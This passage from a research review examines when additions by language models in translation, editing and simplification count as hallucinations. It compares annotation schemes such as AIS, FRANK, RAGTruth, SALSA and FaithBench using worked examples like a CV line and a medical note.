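Vasileva and Sim found that only 3 of CheckAlign's 59 false alarms were strictly explicitation, so helpful explanations added in translation account for little of its low precision. The others included alignment errors and normal variation in wording, and the boundary between these categories was sometimes unclear. For instance, the Italian translation of "keeping our fingers crossed that" included the words for "and we hope", which they found hard to classify.

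This set contained 22 labelled overgenerations and 3 confirmed explicitations, which suggests that helpful additions were rare but doesn't give a reliable rate. Vasileva and Sim looked for explicitations only among CheckAlign's false alarms, so they didn't count any that CheckAlign failed to flag, including most one-word explicitations. The set also covers only one language pair, and its translations date from 2023.

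A few of the 22 additions labelled as overgenerations may also be explicitations. One is in an advertisement that says "these are it" about a garment with pockets and a waistband. The Italian translation is "these trousers are perfect". Naming the trousers looks much like adding "Dalai Lama" to explain "him", which Osmelak and colleagues count as explicitation.

Vasileva and Sim chose the DOJ and Al's examples as illustrations from translations that newer models produced in 2025, not from the 197 segments. They note that only some models are good at such explanations. Newer models may well explain more often, but the study doesn't measure this.

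Human translators don't seem to use explicitation often either. Han and colleagues searched 80,118 pairs of matching Wikipedia sentences, each pairing English with French, Polish or Spanish, for unmatched words near a name. Three translators judged each of the 924 candidates, and a majority accepted 227 as explicitation, or about 0.3% of the pairs. Another 193 candidates got one vote out of three, so the translators often disagreed about what counts. The true share could be higher, because the search was limited to names closely tied to one country. The sentences may also not be translations, since Wikipedia's editors often write articles in different languages independently.

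Osmelak and colleagues collected about 3,000 sentence pairs, mostly from translated TED talks, in twelve language pairs. Nearly half of the 3,754 explicitations were conversions between systems, such as miles into kilometres. Only 8% were classed as added information, such as explaining that a sarong is traditional Malaysian clothing. The collection records what translators did, which wasn't always right. In one example, the translator turned the FDA, the US agency that regulates food and drugs, into the "American Ministry of Health".

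### Adding explanations automatically

If software can't reliably sort additions after the fact, it could instead insert only those that it has a reason to think are true and useful. Han and colleagues built a system that first decides whether a name needs explaining. It compares how closely the name is connected with the two language communities:

prop(*e* | source language) − prop(*e* | target language) > τ

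Here *e* is the person, place or thing, *prop* is a measure such as the length of its Wikipedia article in each language, and the threshold τ sets how large the difference must be. De Villepin, for example, has a direct link in Wikidata to France but not to any English-speaking country. The system requires a large enough difference on several measures, and skips anything with articles in more than 250 languages, since most readers will already know it.

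Han and colleagues then take an explanation from Wikidata or Wikipedia, rather than letting a language model generate one freely, to prevent hallucinations. For the Sambre, the short version adds "river", the medium version adds "river in France and Belgium", and the long version is a footnote of up to three sentences.

Human translators rated the explanations added to English versions of Polish quiz questions, and the decision to add them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision to explain scored 0.71 on average. The explanations scored 0.63 when short, 0.82 when medium and 0.95 when long. The raters objected to "Warsaw, the capital of Poland" as too obvious, and to calling Sejny a "city and urban gmina of Poland" because English readers are more familiar with "town" than with "gmina". Both descriptions are accurate, so drawing on a database helped make the explanations true but didn't ensure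 that readers would want them.

Han and colleagues also had LLaMA answer the quiz questions as the text appeared piece by piece. Explanations improved its scores more in English than in Polish, as expected if they supply what English readers lack. Results for Spanish were similar, except that explanations made almost no difference once the model had seen the whole question. Medium-length explanations helped most, although the raters had preferred the footnotes. But a language model is a doubtful substitute for a foreign reader, and Han and colleagues suggest repeating the test with people.

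People also find it difficult to decide when to explain. Xie (2019), in *Language students acquisition of explicitation*, found that translation students who had learned explicitation applied it inconsistently.

More recently, Osmelak and colleagues trained a classifier on translators' decisions to recognise explicitation. It achieved an accuracy of up to 0.83 in Portuguese and Dutch, languages it had not been trained on, although those tests contained only clear cases. The classifier was trained to separate explicitation from direct translation, and the annotators had discarded mistranslations, so it did not learn to distinguish true explanations from invented ones. Vasileva and Sim propose training a model to make that distinction, using segments that a detector flagged but human translators accepted.

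## What counts as an unwanted addition when people ask a model to edit their own text?

When people ask a model to edit their own writing, such as a job application or a personal essay, the facts are often private. Anyone can look up whether Dominique de Villepin was prime minister of France, but the author may be the only person who can tell whether an addition to their own text is true. The author also has to answer for the addition, because readers will take every word as the author's own.

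### A line in a CV

Suppose Mrs Lind's daughter asks a model to improve her CV for a job application. The model changes a line about the refurbishment of a town library from "Helped run the project" to "Led a team of five".

The new line contains at least three claims: that there was a team, that it had five members and that she led it. Her draft doesn't support any of them, but it doesn't contradict them either, because someone who helps to run a project may well lead a team within it. The addition is therefore an extrinsic hallucination, though it could still be true.

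A web search can't settle the matter. The library's website might include the refurbishment's completion date in June, and even a picture of six people in hard hats, but probably not who reported to whom. Any profile the daughter has on a networking site isn't independent evidence, because she wrote it herself. Finding nothing wouldn't count against the claim, because few small teams leave a public record.

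If she led five people and was too modest to mention it, the addition is true and she may be glad of it. If she took the minutes for the manager who led them, the addition is false and could lose her the job. It could also be true but unwanted, for instance if she is applying for a job without management duties and doesn't want to seem overqualified.

The draft, the instruction and the new line are the same in all three situations. An annotator who sees only these can judge whether the source supports the addition, but not whether the addition is true or wanted. Maynez et al. and Cao et al. counted unverifiable claims as untrue, which would be a mistake if she really led the team. Some annotators label content that needs outside evidence "Out-Dependent", but this assumes that the evidence is public.

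There is little direct evidence of how often models get private facts wrong. The closest comes from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), in which participants revised text from a language model to match their own style. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One participant replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", a correction no outsider could have known to make. The rate may be lower when a model edits a finished text, because it has to supply less of the content than it did for these drafts. But the 31% also excludes any errors that participants didn't notice.

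### What the instruction permits

Suppose the line in the CV reads "Helped run the project wich finish in june". According to the rest of the CV, the project was the library's refurbishment and the daughter wrote its newsletter. How much the model may change depends on what she asked for.

| Instruction | Acceptable edit | Edit that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the grammar | Helped run the project, which finished in June. | Helped run the library's refurbishment, which finished in June. |
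| Make it clearer | Helped run the library's refurbishment, which finished in June. | Helped run the library's refurbishment, which finished on time in June. |
| Expand this | Helped run the library's refurbishment, which finished in June, and wrote its newsletter. | Led a team of five that finished the library's refurbishment in June. |

Someone who asks a model to correct the grammar in a line of their CV probably wants no new content in that line, even if the rest of the CV supports it. If they ask for clarity, the model can add a detail from elsewhere in the text or spell out an abbreviation that readers may not know.

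"Expand this" is the most difficult of the three because it requires new content without supplying any. If the draft is an essay about vaccination, the model can add public facts, which the author can check. For a line in a CV, the model can reuse details from the rest of the document, ask the author for more, or guess. It could also leave a gap, as in "led a team of [number]", though even that assumes the author led a team.

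OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. But the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz adds that models should ask for clarification when they need it.

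These general principles apply fairly clearly to the CV. The daughter presumably wants to impress an employer, so the model could suggest mentioning the size of her team if she led one, but it shouldn't add a number she didn't give.

Careful instructions may not be enough, however. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal narratives. One prompt asked for a general improvement, another only for a rewrite, and a third for an improvement that kept the author's voice. With the third prompt, the models made smaller changes, but mostly in the same direction. This finding is about style, so it is only weak evidence about added content. But Vectara also found that models kept hallucinating in summaries when clearly told not to.

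### Additions by models and by professional editors

A company's help pages also depend on facts that outsiders can't easily check. In *Enhancing Editorial Tasks*, Gabryszak, Röder and colleagues (2024) collected 56 question-and-answer pairs from Deutsche Telekom, a German telecommunications company. Specialist departments had drafted the texts, and professional editors had rewritten them for customers. The researchers then had five models, including GPT-4, rewrite the same drafts.

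In one draft, a duration depended on individual circumstances and the customer's wishes. A model replaced these with factors such as the number of customers in the region, local building regulations and the necessary installation work. Gabryszak and colleagues call this *over-specification* and classify it as a hallucination. All three factors are plausible, but a reader outside Telekom can't tell whether they apply. The prompt's instruction to use examples when appropriate may have encouraged the addition.

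The editors added facts too. One draft explained that customers who move abroad can end their contracts early, and the editor added that customers who go abroad for a short stay can suspend theirs. Under the faithfulness rule, this is as much a hallucination as the model's list of factors. But the editor worked for Telekom and presumably knew the company's terms or could ask a colleague, whereas the model had only the draft and the prompt.

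This difference also affected the evaluation. GPT-4 rated how much of the information in the editors' versions also appeared in the models' rewrites, and the average score was only 3.4 out of 5. Gabryszak and colleagues note that some of the editors' versions included information missing from the drafts. The models therefore lost marks for leaving out facts they had no way of knowing. Training a model to improve this score would teach it to guess such facts.

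GPT-4 also rated the rewrites for hallucination, and every model averaged at least 4.6 out of 5, where 5 meant none. The researchers inspected 100 of the hallucinations it reported and found that its main mistake was counting omissions as hallucinations, although they had instructed it not to. They don't report how many of the others were over-specifications.

Seven Telekom editors compared pairs of rewrites. When one rewrite was by a human and the other by a model, they preferred the human's 54.3% of the time and the model's 41.9%. Across all comparisons, editors who judged the same pair chose the same answer only 49% of the time. They judged each text as a whole, so their choices don't show what they thought of the additions.

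Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied what models change when asked to improve an argument. On average, the models shortened student essays by 5% to 37%, depending on the essay collection, but made very short arguments about 40% longer. Huber and Niklaus suggest that the models added detail to improve the short texts. If so, models are especially likely to add content to a brief CV entry.

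Such additions can be hard to spot. Llama 3.1, the strongest model in the study, added only about one entirely new sentence for every 20 short arguments, so it probably put most new material into existing sentences. Across all the collections, it also used many more appositions, phrases such as "the project's manager" in "Anna, the project's manager". A program that looked only for new sentences would miss these.

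Huber and Niklaus also compared ten of Llama's rewrites from each collection with the originals by hand. When an essay already had references, the model sometimes invented more. A search can show that a cited work doesn't exist. But a reference also implies that the student consulted the work, which could be false even if the work exists, and only the student would know.

In a separate blind test, two reviewers preferred Llama's version to the original 79% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the rewrites read well, but the reviewers hadn't written the essays, so they may not have known whether any added details were true. Similarly, an employer might prefer "Led a team of five" to "Helped run the project", whether or not it was true.

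### How benchmarks measure what an edit preserves

An early benchmark for open-ended rewriting was OpenRewriteEval, which Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RewriteLM*, built from 1,629 texts. Each came with an instruction and a human-written rewrite. To measure how well a rewrite preserved the content, they used a program that estimates entailment, and applied it in both directions:

- source ⊨ rewrite: a low score suggests additions or contradictions
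- rewrite ⊨ source: a low score suggests omissions

A model could get a perfect score on both by returning the text unchanged. Shu and colleagues therefore also calculated the *edit ratio*, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the source into the rewrite, divided by the length of the source. On the first entailment score, ChatGPT got 0.95 and the human rewrites got 0.94. But ChatGPT's edit ratio was only 0.13, compared with 0.71 for the human rewrites, so it had much less opportunity to add anything.

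The entailment score also seems to be a poor measure of additions. When people expanded 102 of the texts, they roughly doubled the length, yet the expanded versions still scored 0.92 for support from the source. Rewrites that changed only the formality scored lower (0.87), although they were on average only 12% longer than their sources. The expansions may have mostly repeated or spelled out what was already there, or the program may have missed a lot of new content.

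Shu and colleagues used similar scores to train their own model. They counted an expansion as good only if it was at least twice as long as the source and scored at least 0.7 for entailment in both directions. A writer can meet both conditions with a long text by spelling out what it implies, but a phrase as short as "Helped run the project" seems hard to double in length without padding.

One of the illustrations in *RewriteLM* contains an unrequested addition. The instruction was only to make a text about feeding children easy to understand. The source mentions five food groups, including fats and sugars. The rewrite lists the five groups as "dairy, vegetables, grains, meat and beans, and fruits", although the source never mentions fruit. It then calls chocolate "a fat and sugar food", although fats and sugars aren't on its list.

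Five language experts also rated 80 of the examples from 0 to 2. The human rewrites averaged 1.95 for preserving content, compared with 1.84 for the researchers' best model and 1.78 for ChatGPT. Ratings for factuality were higher and closer together, between 1.93 and 1.99 for all the rewrites. With a text like the CV, a rater could judge only whether an addition sounded plausible.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tests what happens when a model edits the same document many times. It introduced DELEGATE-52, which simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. The leading models of April 2026 damaged an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. The errors were rare but severe. The damage was worse in larger documents and when irrelevant files were present, and giving the models tools did not help. The 25%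 includes every kind of damage, so it can't be used to estimate how much the models added.

Repeated editing also makes additions harder to trace, because each output becomes the source for the next edit. Suppose the daughter overlooks "Led a team of five" and later asks for a more formal version. If the model writes "Managed a team of five people", the new line is faithful to the draft she gave it. A checker would have to compare the new line with her original line to detect the addition.

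## How do the common labelling schemes classify additions?

A labelling scheme consists of a set of labels, a unit of text to label, and guidelines for choosing between the labels. Some schemes, such as FaithBench, have categories between "faithful" and "hallucinated", but six others don't. Three of those six are for checking whether a source supports a text, and three are for assessing simplified texts, where explanations are often part of the task.

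The six schemes differ most on true additions. The added definition of warfarin is an error under three of them and acceptable under two. Under the sixth, it is labelled an insertion, which doesn't mark it as good or bad.

### Schemes that accept only what the source supports

The simplest scheme has two labels, attributable and not attributable. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. If P is the source and *s* is a statement in the output, *s* is attributable when a *generic hearer* would affirm this sentence:

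"According to P, *s*"

The generic hearer is an idealised ordinary listener, much like the typical reader in the looser definition of entailment, who can do arithmetic and draw everyday conclusions. For example, if a source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, the hearer would accept that, according to the source, he was 25 at the time. The hearer would likewise accept the inference that Mrs Lind was still taking warfarin three months after her diagnosis.

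Real annotators, however, know different things. Suppose a source lists the running times of three films, and the output gives their total, 558 minutes, as the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Only an annotator who knows that these films make up the trilogy can agree that the source supports the output. Rashkin and colleagues accept that such differences are partly unavoidable.

Under the guidelines, annotators apply the test strictly and ignore whether the source is correct. They judge the output as a whole, so one unsupported detail makes all of it fail. In one example, a document states that the New York subway opened in 1904, and the answer "late 1904" fails.

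This strictness also applies to correct background knowledge. In another example, a summary of a rugby report names the stadium and mentions "the sarries pack". The guidelines reject both details as unsupported and say that "the sarries" refers to the opposing team. The stadium is correct, and "the sarries" is in fact the usual nickname of Saracens, the club the report is about, so a rugby fan would have seen nothing wrong with either detail.

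Systems that copy therefore score higher under this scheme. Rashkin and colleagues tested summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, excluding any that annotators couldn't understand without the article. A system that only extracts sentences scored 99.4%, one that writes its own scored 87.2%, and the journalists' summaries scored 54.1%. One journalist had added that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league. The article didn't mention this, but sports readers may well have known it.

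Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, use an equally strict rule but ask for more detail. Annotators first decide whether each summary sentence is "factual", which here means supported by the article. If it isn't, they choose from seven types of error. Five are mistakes about how things are related, the things themselves, the circumstances (such as time or place), what a pronoun refers to, and how statements connect. The sixth is grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

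The seventh is the *out-of-article error*, for information that is not in the article. Pagnoni and colleagues justify it by saying that summaries "should only contain information that can be deduced from the original text". Under this rule, a summary could include the inference about Mrs Lind, which can be deduced from the text, but not the definition of warfarin. Because the article is the only authority, even a true addition counts as "not factual" if it can't be deduced from the article, whereas most of the research on true additions would call it "factual".

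### How RAGTruth marks true additions

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, also treat unsupported content as hallucination, but they note cases where it may be true. Their data come from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model receives documents or records and must base its output on them. Six models answered questions, described local businesses and summarised news, producing 17,790 responses. Annotators marked spans in the responses and gave each span one of four labels.

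| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | A direct contradiction of the source | The restaurant takes reservations, when its record says it doesn't |
| Subtle conflict | A change of wording that alters the meaning | "Disqualified" trademarks instead of "disparaging" ones |
| Evident baseless information | Invented details without support | A divorced couple "later reconciled", when the article mentions no reconciliation |
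| Subtle baseless information | Inferred details, opinions or assumptions about what is normal | "Cooked onions", when the recipe just has onions |

The definition of warfarin doesn't fit either kind of baseless information well, since it is neither invented nor an assumption. "Evident" seems closer, because the definition is an explicit fact that the note lacks. An annotator could also mark a valid inference as baseless because of the phrase "inferred details", though Niu and colleagues add that subtle baseless information can't be verified. The inference about Mrs Lind can be verified from the dates in the note.

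A span that may be true keeps its hallucination label but also gets an "implicit_true" flag. Examples include the name of a local officer the source doesn't name, or a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. Anyone who wants to allow true additions can stop counting the flagged spans as hallucinations.

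The flag appears on 1,928 of the 14,289 spans, or 13.5%. The share is 29% in answers to questions, 10% in business descriptions and 8% in news summaries. These figures aren't comparable with the half that Cao and colleagues found among entities added to BBC summaries, because RAGTruth's total includes contradictions and its spans can be whole clauses. Niu and colleagues don't describe how annotators checked whether a span was true, so the flag is better read as "plausibly true".

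A second flag covers business descriptions that treat a blank field as a "no", for example by saying that a bar has no outdoor seating when the record has no entry for it. There are 1,642 such spans.

The prompt for news summaries asked only for a summary within a certain number of words and didn't forbid outside knowledge, unlike the prompt for answering questions, which included instructions to rely strictly on the passages. Some additions to the summaries therefore count as hallucinations under a rule the models were never given. The flag also doesn't record whether an addition was useful, so the definition of warfarin and the rat-poison fact would get the same label and flag.

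### Schemes that label edits

Researchers who study simplification can't treat every addition as a fault, because editors add explanations on purpose. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, handle this by separating the kind of change from its size. Crowdworkers compared a simplified sentence with its original and gave three scores, for information inserted, deleted and substituted:

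- 0: no change, or a trivial one
- 1: a real change that preserves the main idea
- 2: a change that doesn't preserve the main idea
- −1: gibberish

Changing "I went on a trip last week" to "I went on a trip to Alaska last week" is an insertion. Devaraj and colleagues acknowledge that insertions can usefully define jargon, and they say in a footnote that they use "error" to include changes that some would find acceptable. But the scores measure only how far the text has moved from the main idea. The helpful definition of warfarin, the useless rat-poison fact and the invented leg pain would all be level 1 insertions.

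Annotators also compare single sentences, so information from elsewhere in the source can look new. In the Newsela news stories, 31% of the professional editors' sentences had an insertion at level 1 or 2, compared with 7% in a dataset based on Simple English Wikipedia. The editors had rewritten whole articles, so some of the information labelled as inserted had moved from a neighbouring sentence. Similarly, the inference about Mrs Lind depends on the word "June" in the note's second sentence, so an annotator who saw only the first sentence would have to call it an insertion.

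Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, give good and bad additions different labels. Their scheme, SALSA, has 21 types of edit, and annotators apply it in four steps:

1. Mark each edit, such as an insertion, a deletion or a substitution.
2. Decide whether it leaves the sentence with more, less, the same or different information.
3. Classify it as a successful edit, a trivial one or an error.
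4. Rate how much it helps or harms, from 1 (minor) to 3 (major).

A successful addition is an *elaboration*, which must be meaningful, relevant and correct. It may clarify a vague term, give background or explain general knowledge that the audience lacks. An unsuccessful addition can be factually wrong, irrelevant, contradictory or repetitive. For example, in a sentence about volatile organic chemicals, the addition "which harm our environment" is an elaboration, while "unlike low vapor pressure chemicals" is irrelevant. Annotators check facts against outside knowledge, using common sense and limited research.

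SALSA has no "hallucination" label because Heineman and colleagues found earlier definitions too ambiguous. They suggest that their "factual error" label can be read as extrinsic hallucination, but the two don't match, because even a true addition is extrinsic by the usual definition, while SALSA can count it as a success.

Heineman and colleagues give an example of effective elaboration in which GPT-3.5 added the name Klaus Iohannis to a sentence about Romanian politics that mentioned "his second term" without naming the man. If the name appeared nowhere in the source, the addition would be labelled differently under the stricter schemes, as an out-of-article error in FRANK and as baseless information in RAGTruth, where it would also get the flag for true content.

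### Adding the reader's needs to the definition

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, bring the reader into the definition itself. They treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "doctors – found – a clot". Let *F*src be the facts in the source, *F*gen those in the simplified text, and *F*imp those that are important for the purpose of the simplification. Two kinds of addition are then:

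clarification = (*F*gen ∩ *F*imp) \ *F*src

out-of-scope generation = *F*gen \ (*F*imp ∪ *F*src)

The sign ∩ means "in both sets", ∪ means "in either set" and \ means "except those in". A new fact counts as a clarification, not an error, if it matters to the reader. Otherwise, it is an error called out-of-scope generation. The second formula follows the paper's wording because the printed version leaves out *F*src, and so would also penalise a text for keeping an unimportant fact from the source.

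This scheme covers support, truth and usefulness separately. The definition of warfarin is a clarification for Mrs Lind's daughter but out of scope for a pharmacist. A false addition is a "faithfulness hallucination" if it contradicts the source and a "factuality hallucination" if it doesn't. "Faithfulness" is narrower here than in most other work, where any unsupported content is unfaithful. Another label, "topic shift", covers facts unrelated to the subject of the source.

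*F*imp is the weak point, because somebody has to decide what matters. Vendeville and colleagues leave that decision to be made for each audience. Ten annotators applied the scheme to simplified sentences from scientific abstracts, and in 2,659 annotations they marked out-of-scope generation 418 times and factuality hallucination 23 times. By their labels, most of the additions they objected to were unnecessary rather than false. That conclusion depends on their guesses about the reader and their knowledge of the science. The published labels cover only errors, so they can't be used to count the good clarifications the systems added.

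### The running example under six schemes

The table applies the published wording of each scheme to the rewrites for Mrs Lind's daughter. The paraphrase passes under all six.

| Scheme | Inference | Definition | Rat poison | Leg pain | Right leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS, Rashkin and colleagues | Attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues | No error | Out-of-article error | Out-of-article error | Out-of-article error | Circumstance error |
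| RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues | No hallucination | Baseless, flagged as possibly true | Baseless, flagged as possibly true | Baseless | Evident conflict |
| Devaraj and colleagues | Insertion, level 1, if compared with the first sentence only | Insertion, level 1 | Insertion, level 1 | Insertion, level 1 | Substitution, level 1 or 2 |
| SALSA, Heineman and colleagues | No error | Elaboration | Irrelevant | Elaboration or factual error | Contradiction or information rewrite |
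| Vendeville and colleagues | No error | Clarification, not an error | Out-of-scope generation | Factuality hallucination or out-of-scope generation | Faithfulness hallucination |

Changing "left leg" to "right leg" is the easiest case to classify, because every scheme has a label for a statement that conflicts with the source. Even so, two SALSA labels fit it. A "contradiction" can be a changed phrase that contradicts the original, and the example of an "information rewrite" replaces "increasing" with "decreasing", which is a similar change.

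The definition's label depends on a few words in each scheme's guidelines. AIS ("fully supported"), FRANK ("deduced from the original text") and RAGTruth ("not substantiated") all exclude it, while SALSA ("relevant and correct") and Vendeville and colleagues ("important") allow it. The wording of these last two schemes also distinguishes the definition from the rat-poison fact, which the other four schemes cannot do.

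The leg pain shows a disadvantage of the more permissive wording. SALSA defines a factual error as a claim that outside evidence shows to be incorrect, but a search can't establish whether Mrs Lind's leg hurt. Because the claim is relevant and leg pain is common in people with a clot, an annotator could find it believable and mark an invented symptom as a good elaboration. Heineman and colleagues intended their error types to capture any possible hallucination, but included no label for an addition that nobody can check.

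The formula and the written description also differ in the scheme by Vendeville and colleagues. The formula counts any false fact on the topic that doesn't contradict the source as a factuality hallucination, while the description requires the fact to conflict with widely accepted truths, which the leg pain doesn't. An annotator would have to know the patient to apply the formula correctly.

Under AIS, FRANK and RAGTruth, annotators can reject the leg pain without knowing anything about Mrs Lind, because the note doesn't mention it. These schemes' strict wording is therefore safer for private facts, such as symptoms or "Led a team of five" in a CV. For public facts, which annotators can look up, it mostly leads them to reject useful explanations.

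### How consistently annotators applied the schemes

| Scheme | Unit | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | Whole output | Five trained staff | Krippendorff's alpha 0.69 for summaries |
| FRANK | Sentence | Three crowdworkers | Fleiss' kappa 0.58 on whether there is an error, 0.39 on its type |
| RAGTruth | Span | Two graduates, and a third review if they differed considerably | 91.8% for responses, 78.8% for spans |
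| Devaraj and colleagues | Pair of sentences | Three crowdworkers | Krippendorff's alpha 0.425 for insertions |
| SALSA | Edit | Three students, and a fourth to merge their selections | Krippendorff's alpha 0.45 for marking insertions |
| Vendeville and colleagues | Sentence | Five, on a test set of 104 | Fleiss' kappa 0.02 to 0.26 for errors of information and simplification |

These figures are based on different texts, units and statistics, so they can't be used to rank the schemes. RAGTruth's percentages, for example, aren't corrected for chance. About 43% of its responses ended up with a hallucination label. If each annotator flagged that share, the response-level agreement of 91.8% would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83. That is high, but it measures only agreement on whether a response contains any hallucination. Raw agreement on the spans themselves was 13 percentage points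 lower.

Within a single study, annotators agree less as the question becomes more specific. Pagnoni and colleagues got a kappa of 0.58 for the yes-or-no question but 0.39 for the type of error, even though they calculated the second figure only on sentences that all three annotators had rejected. Annotators often confused out-of-article errors with wrong relations because they disagreed about whether the article contained enough information to check a relation.

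In SALSA, annotators agreed fairly well on insertions but hardly at all on substitutions that add information (an alpha of 0.15). They often couldn't decide whether the new words added any information. One simplification replaced a fort's "heroic resistance" with defenders who "gave their lives to save the city". Heineman and colleagues consider it valid to read this as either a paraphrase or new information.

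Researchers also disagree about whether annotators should judge single sentences or whole summaries. In a pilot study by Pagnoni and colleagues, annotators agreed less when they rated whole summaries on a scale than when they judged single sentences. Rashkin and colleagues kept the whole summary as the unit because two sentences that are each supported can mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

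The way researchers combine annotators' votes also affects the error rates they report. For FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues took BBC summaries from the four models that Maynez and colleagues had tested. They found errors in 83.7% of the BertS2S summaries and 96.9% of the PtGen ones, compared with hallucination rates of 73.1% and 75.3% in the earlier study. Part of the gap is probably due to the voting rules, since FRANK required only a majority of annotators, whereas Maynez and colleagues required all three to mark at least one word in common. The samples also differed, and FRANK counts bad grammar as an error.

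### One competition, two rules

The scheme by Vendeville and colleagues became part of a competition in 2025, the SimpleText track of CLEF, a European series of shared tests for search and language software. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, took part and describe three tasks on added and distorted content:

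- identify "creative generation", meaning sentences without a basis in the source, both with and without access to the source
- detect and classify distortions of information in simplified sentences
- produce simplified texts that avoid creative generation

The second task uses the labels from Vendeville and colleagues, which don't count a helpful definition as an error. In the third task, systems have to avoid any content that isn't in the source, so the same definition would count as an error.

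Uneven labels make the results on the first task look better than they are. Marturi and Elwazzan's combined system, which used the sources, classified 91% of the simplified sentences correctly, and so did a program they trained on those sentences alone. But one of their methods had a precision of 0.90 despite ranking sentences no better than chance. This implies that about nine in ten sentences had the same label, so a program that gave every sentence that label would be right about 90% of the time.

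For the third task, Marturi and Elwazzan had the open model Llama 3.3 70B revise simplified texts until the source supported everything in them. On 217 plain-language summaries, one system's score on SARI, a standard measure of simplification, fell from 42.98 to 33.41. A system scores higher on SARI when it adds, deletes and keeps the same words as a human editor, so a text can lose points by returning to the original wording as well as by losing explanations. Llama's instructions were to make each text "fully grounded in the reference document", which would have meant deleting both the definition of warfarin and the leg pain.

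## What happens when a scheme adds a category between faithful and hallucinated?

With only two labels, an annotator has to give the true definition of warfarin the same label as either the paraphrase or the invented leg pain. RAGTruth has a flag for true content, but a flagged addition still counts as a hallucination. Other researchers have created a *middle category*, a separate label for additions that are neither faithful nor plainly wrong. Some reserve it for true additions, and others for additions that a reader would accept or that annotators dispute.

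### World knowledge and circumstantial evidence

*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) has an early example of a middle category, called *world knowledge*. Two annotators marked errors in 600 summaries that the pretrained models BART and PEGASUS had written of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles. When a summary included something the article didn't cover, the annotators looked it up in Wikipedia. They labelled it *world knowledge* if Wikipedia confirmed it and an *extrinsic error* if not.

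The guidelines illustrate this with an article about an aid worker kidnapped in Quetta and later killed. The summary says that "Islamist militants in Pakistan" killed him. "Pakistan" counts as world knowledge because Wikipedia confirms that Quetta is there. "Islamist militants" counts as an extrinsic error because the annotators could not confirm it from either the article or Wikipedia. The error label therefore includes claims that may be true.

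Cao and Wang compared several ways of making summaries more accurate. On the BBC articles, every method also reduced the number of summaries containing world knowledge. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, that number stayed about the same or rose. If all unsupported content had shared one label, the loss of true additions on the BBC articles would have looked like an improvement.

The two annotators agreed only modestly, even though the test for world knowledge sounds objective and they discussed their disagreements after every 50 articles (100 summaries). Fleiss' kappa was 0.35 on the BBC summaries and 0.45 on the others.

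Details added to a summary of a private conversation can't be checked against Wikipedia. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) studies summaries of this kind. In one chat, Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is the natural reading, though neither of them says so. Ferracane and colleagues call this a *circumstantial inference*, a plausible conclusion from indirect evidence. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation leave out what they both already know. Two parents have no reason to tell each other whose son Johnny is, so anyone summarising the chat for an outsider has to guess.

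Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of those by BART. Ferracane and colleagues still classify these inferences as errors, but argue that they can be reasonable in everyday conversation. They are more wary of medical inferences, such as concluding that a patient has diabetes because the doctor discussed blood sugar. The leg pain in the rewrite for Mrs Lind's daughter is the same kind of inference, since pain is a common sign of a clot.

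The evidence for such guesses can be thin. Greg calls Betsy "honey", which helps suggest they are a couple. In another chat, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible because both speakers would already know how they are related, but "Honey" could equally suggest a couple.

They also have a separate error type for world knowledge. In one example, a speaker plans to vote for "Biden", and the summary adds the first name "Joe", which counts as an error. *FaithBench* uses almost the same example to illustrate a harmless addition.

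### Benign, questionable and unwanted

In *FaithBench*, annotators mark any part of a summary that the passage doesn't support, or that they suspect it doesn't, and choose from three labels:

- *Questionable*: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- *Benign*: definitely a hallucination, but general knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up, "such that a reader finds it acceptable or welcomed".
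- *Unwanted*: a clear hallucination that isn't benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if the passage doesn't support it and it isn't factual either.

The guidelines include short examples.

| Passage | Summary | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Last August | The August of last year | Questionable |
| Tesla's Model S costs $79,000 | Tesla makes the Model S | Benign |
| I ate a lot for lunch | Overeating causes obesity | Benign |
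| I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy | Unwanted (extrinsic) |
| I ate the pizza | I threw the pizza away | Unwanted (intrinsic) |

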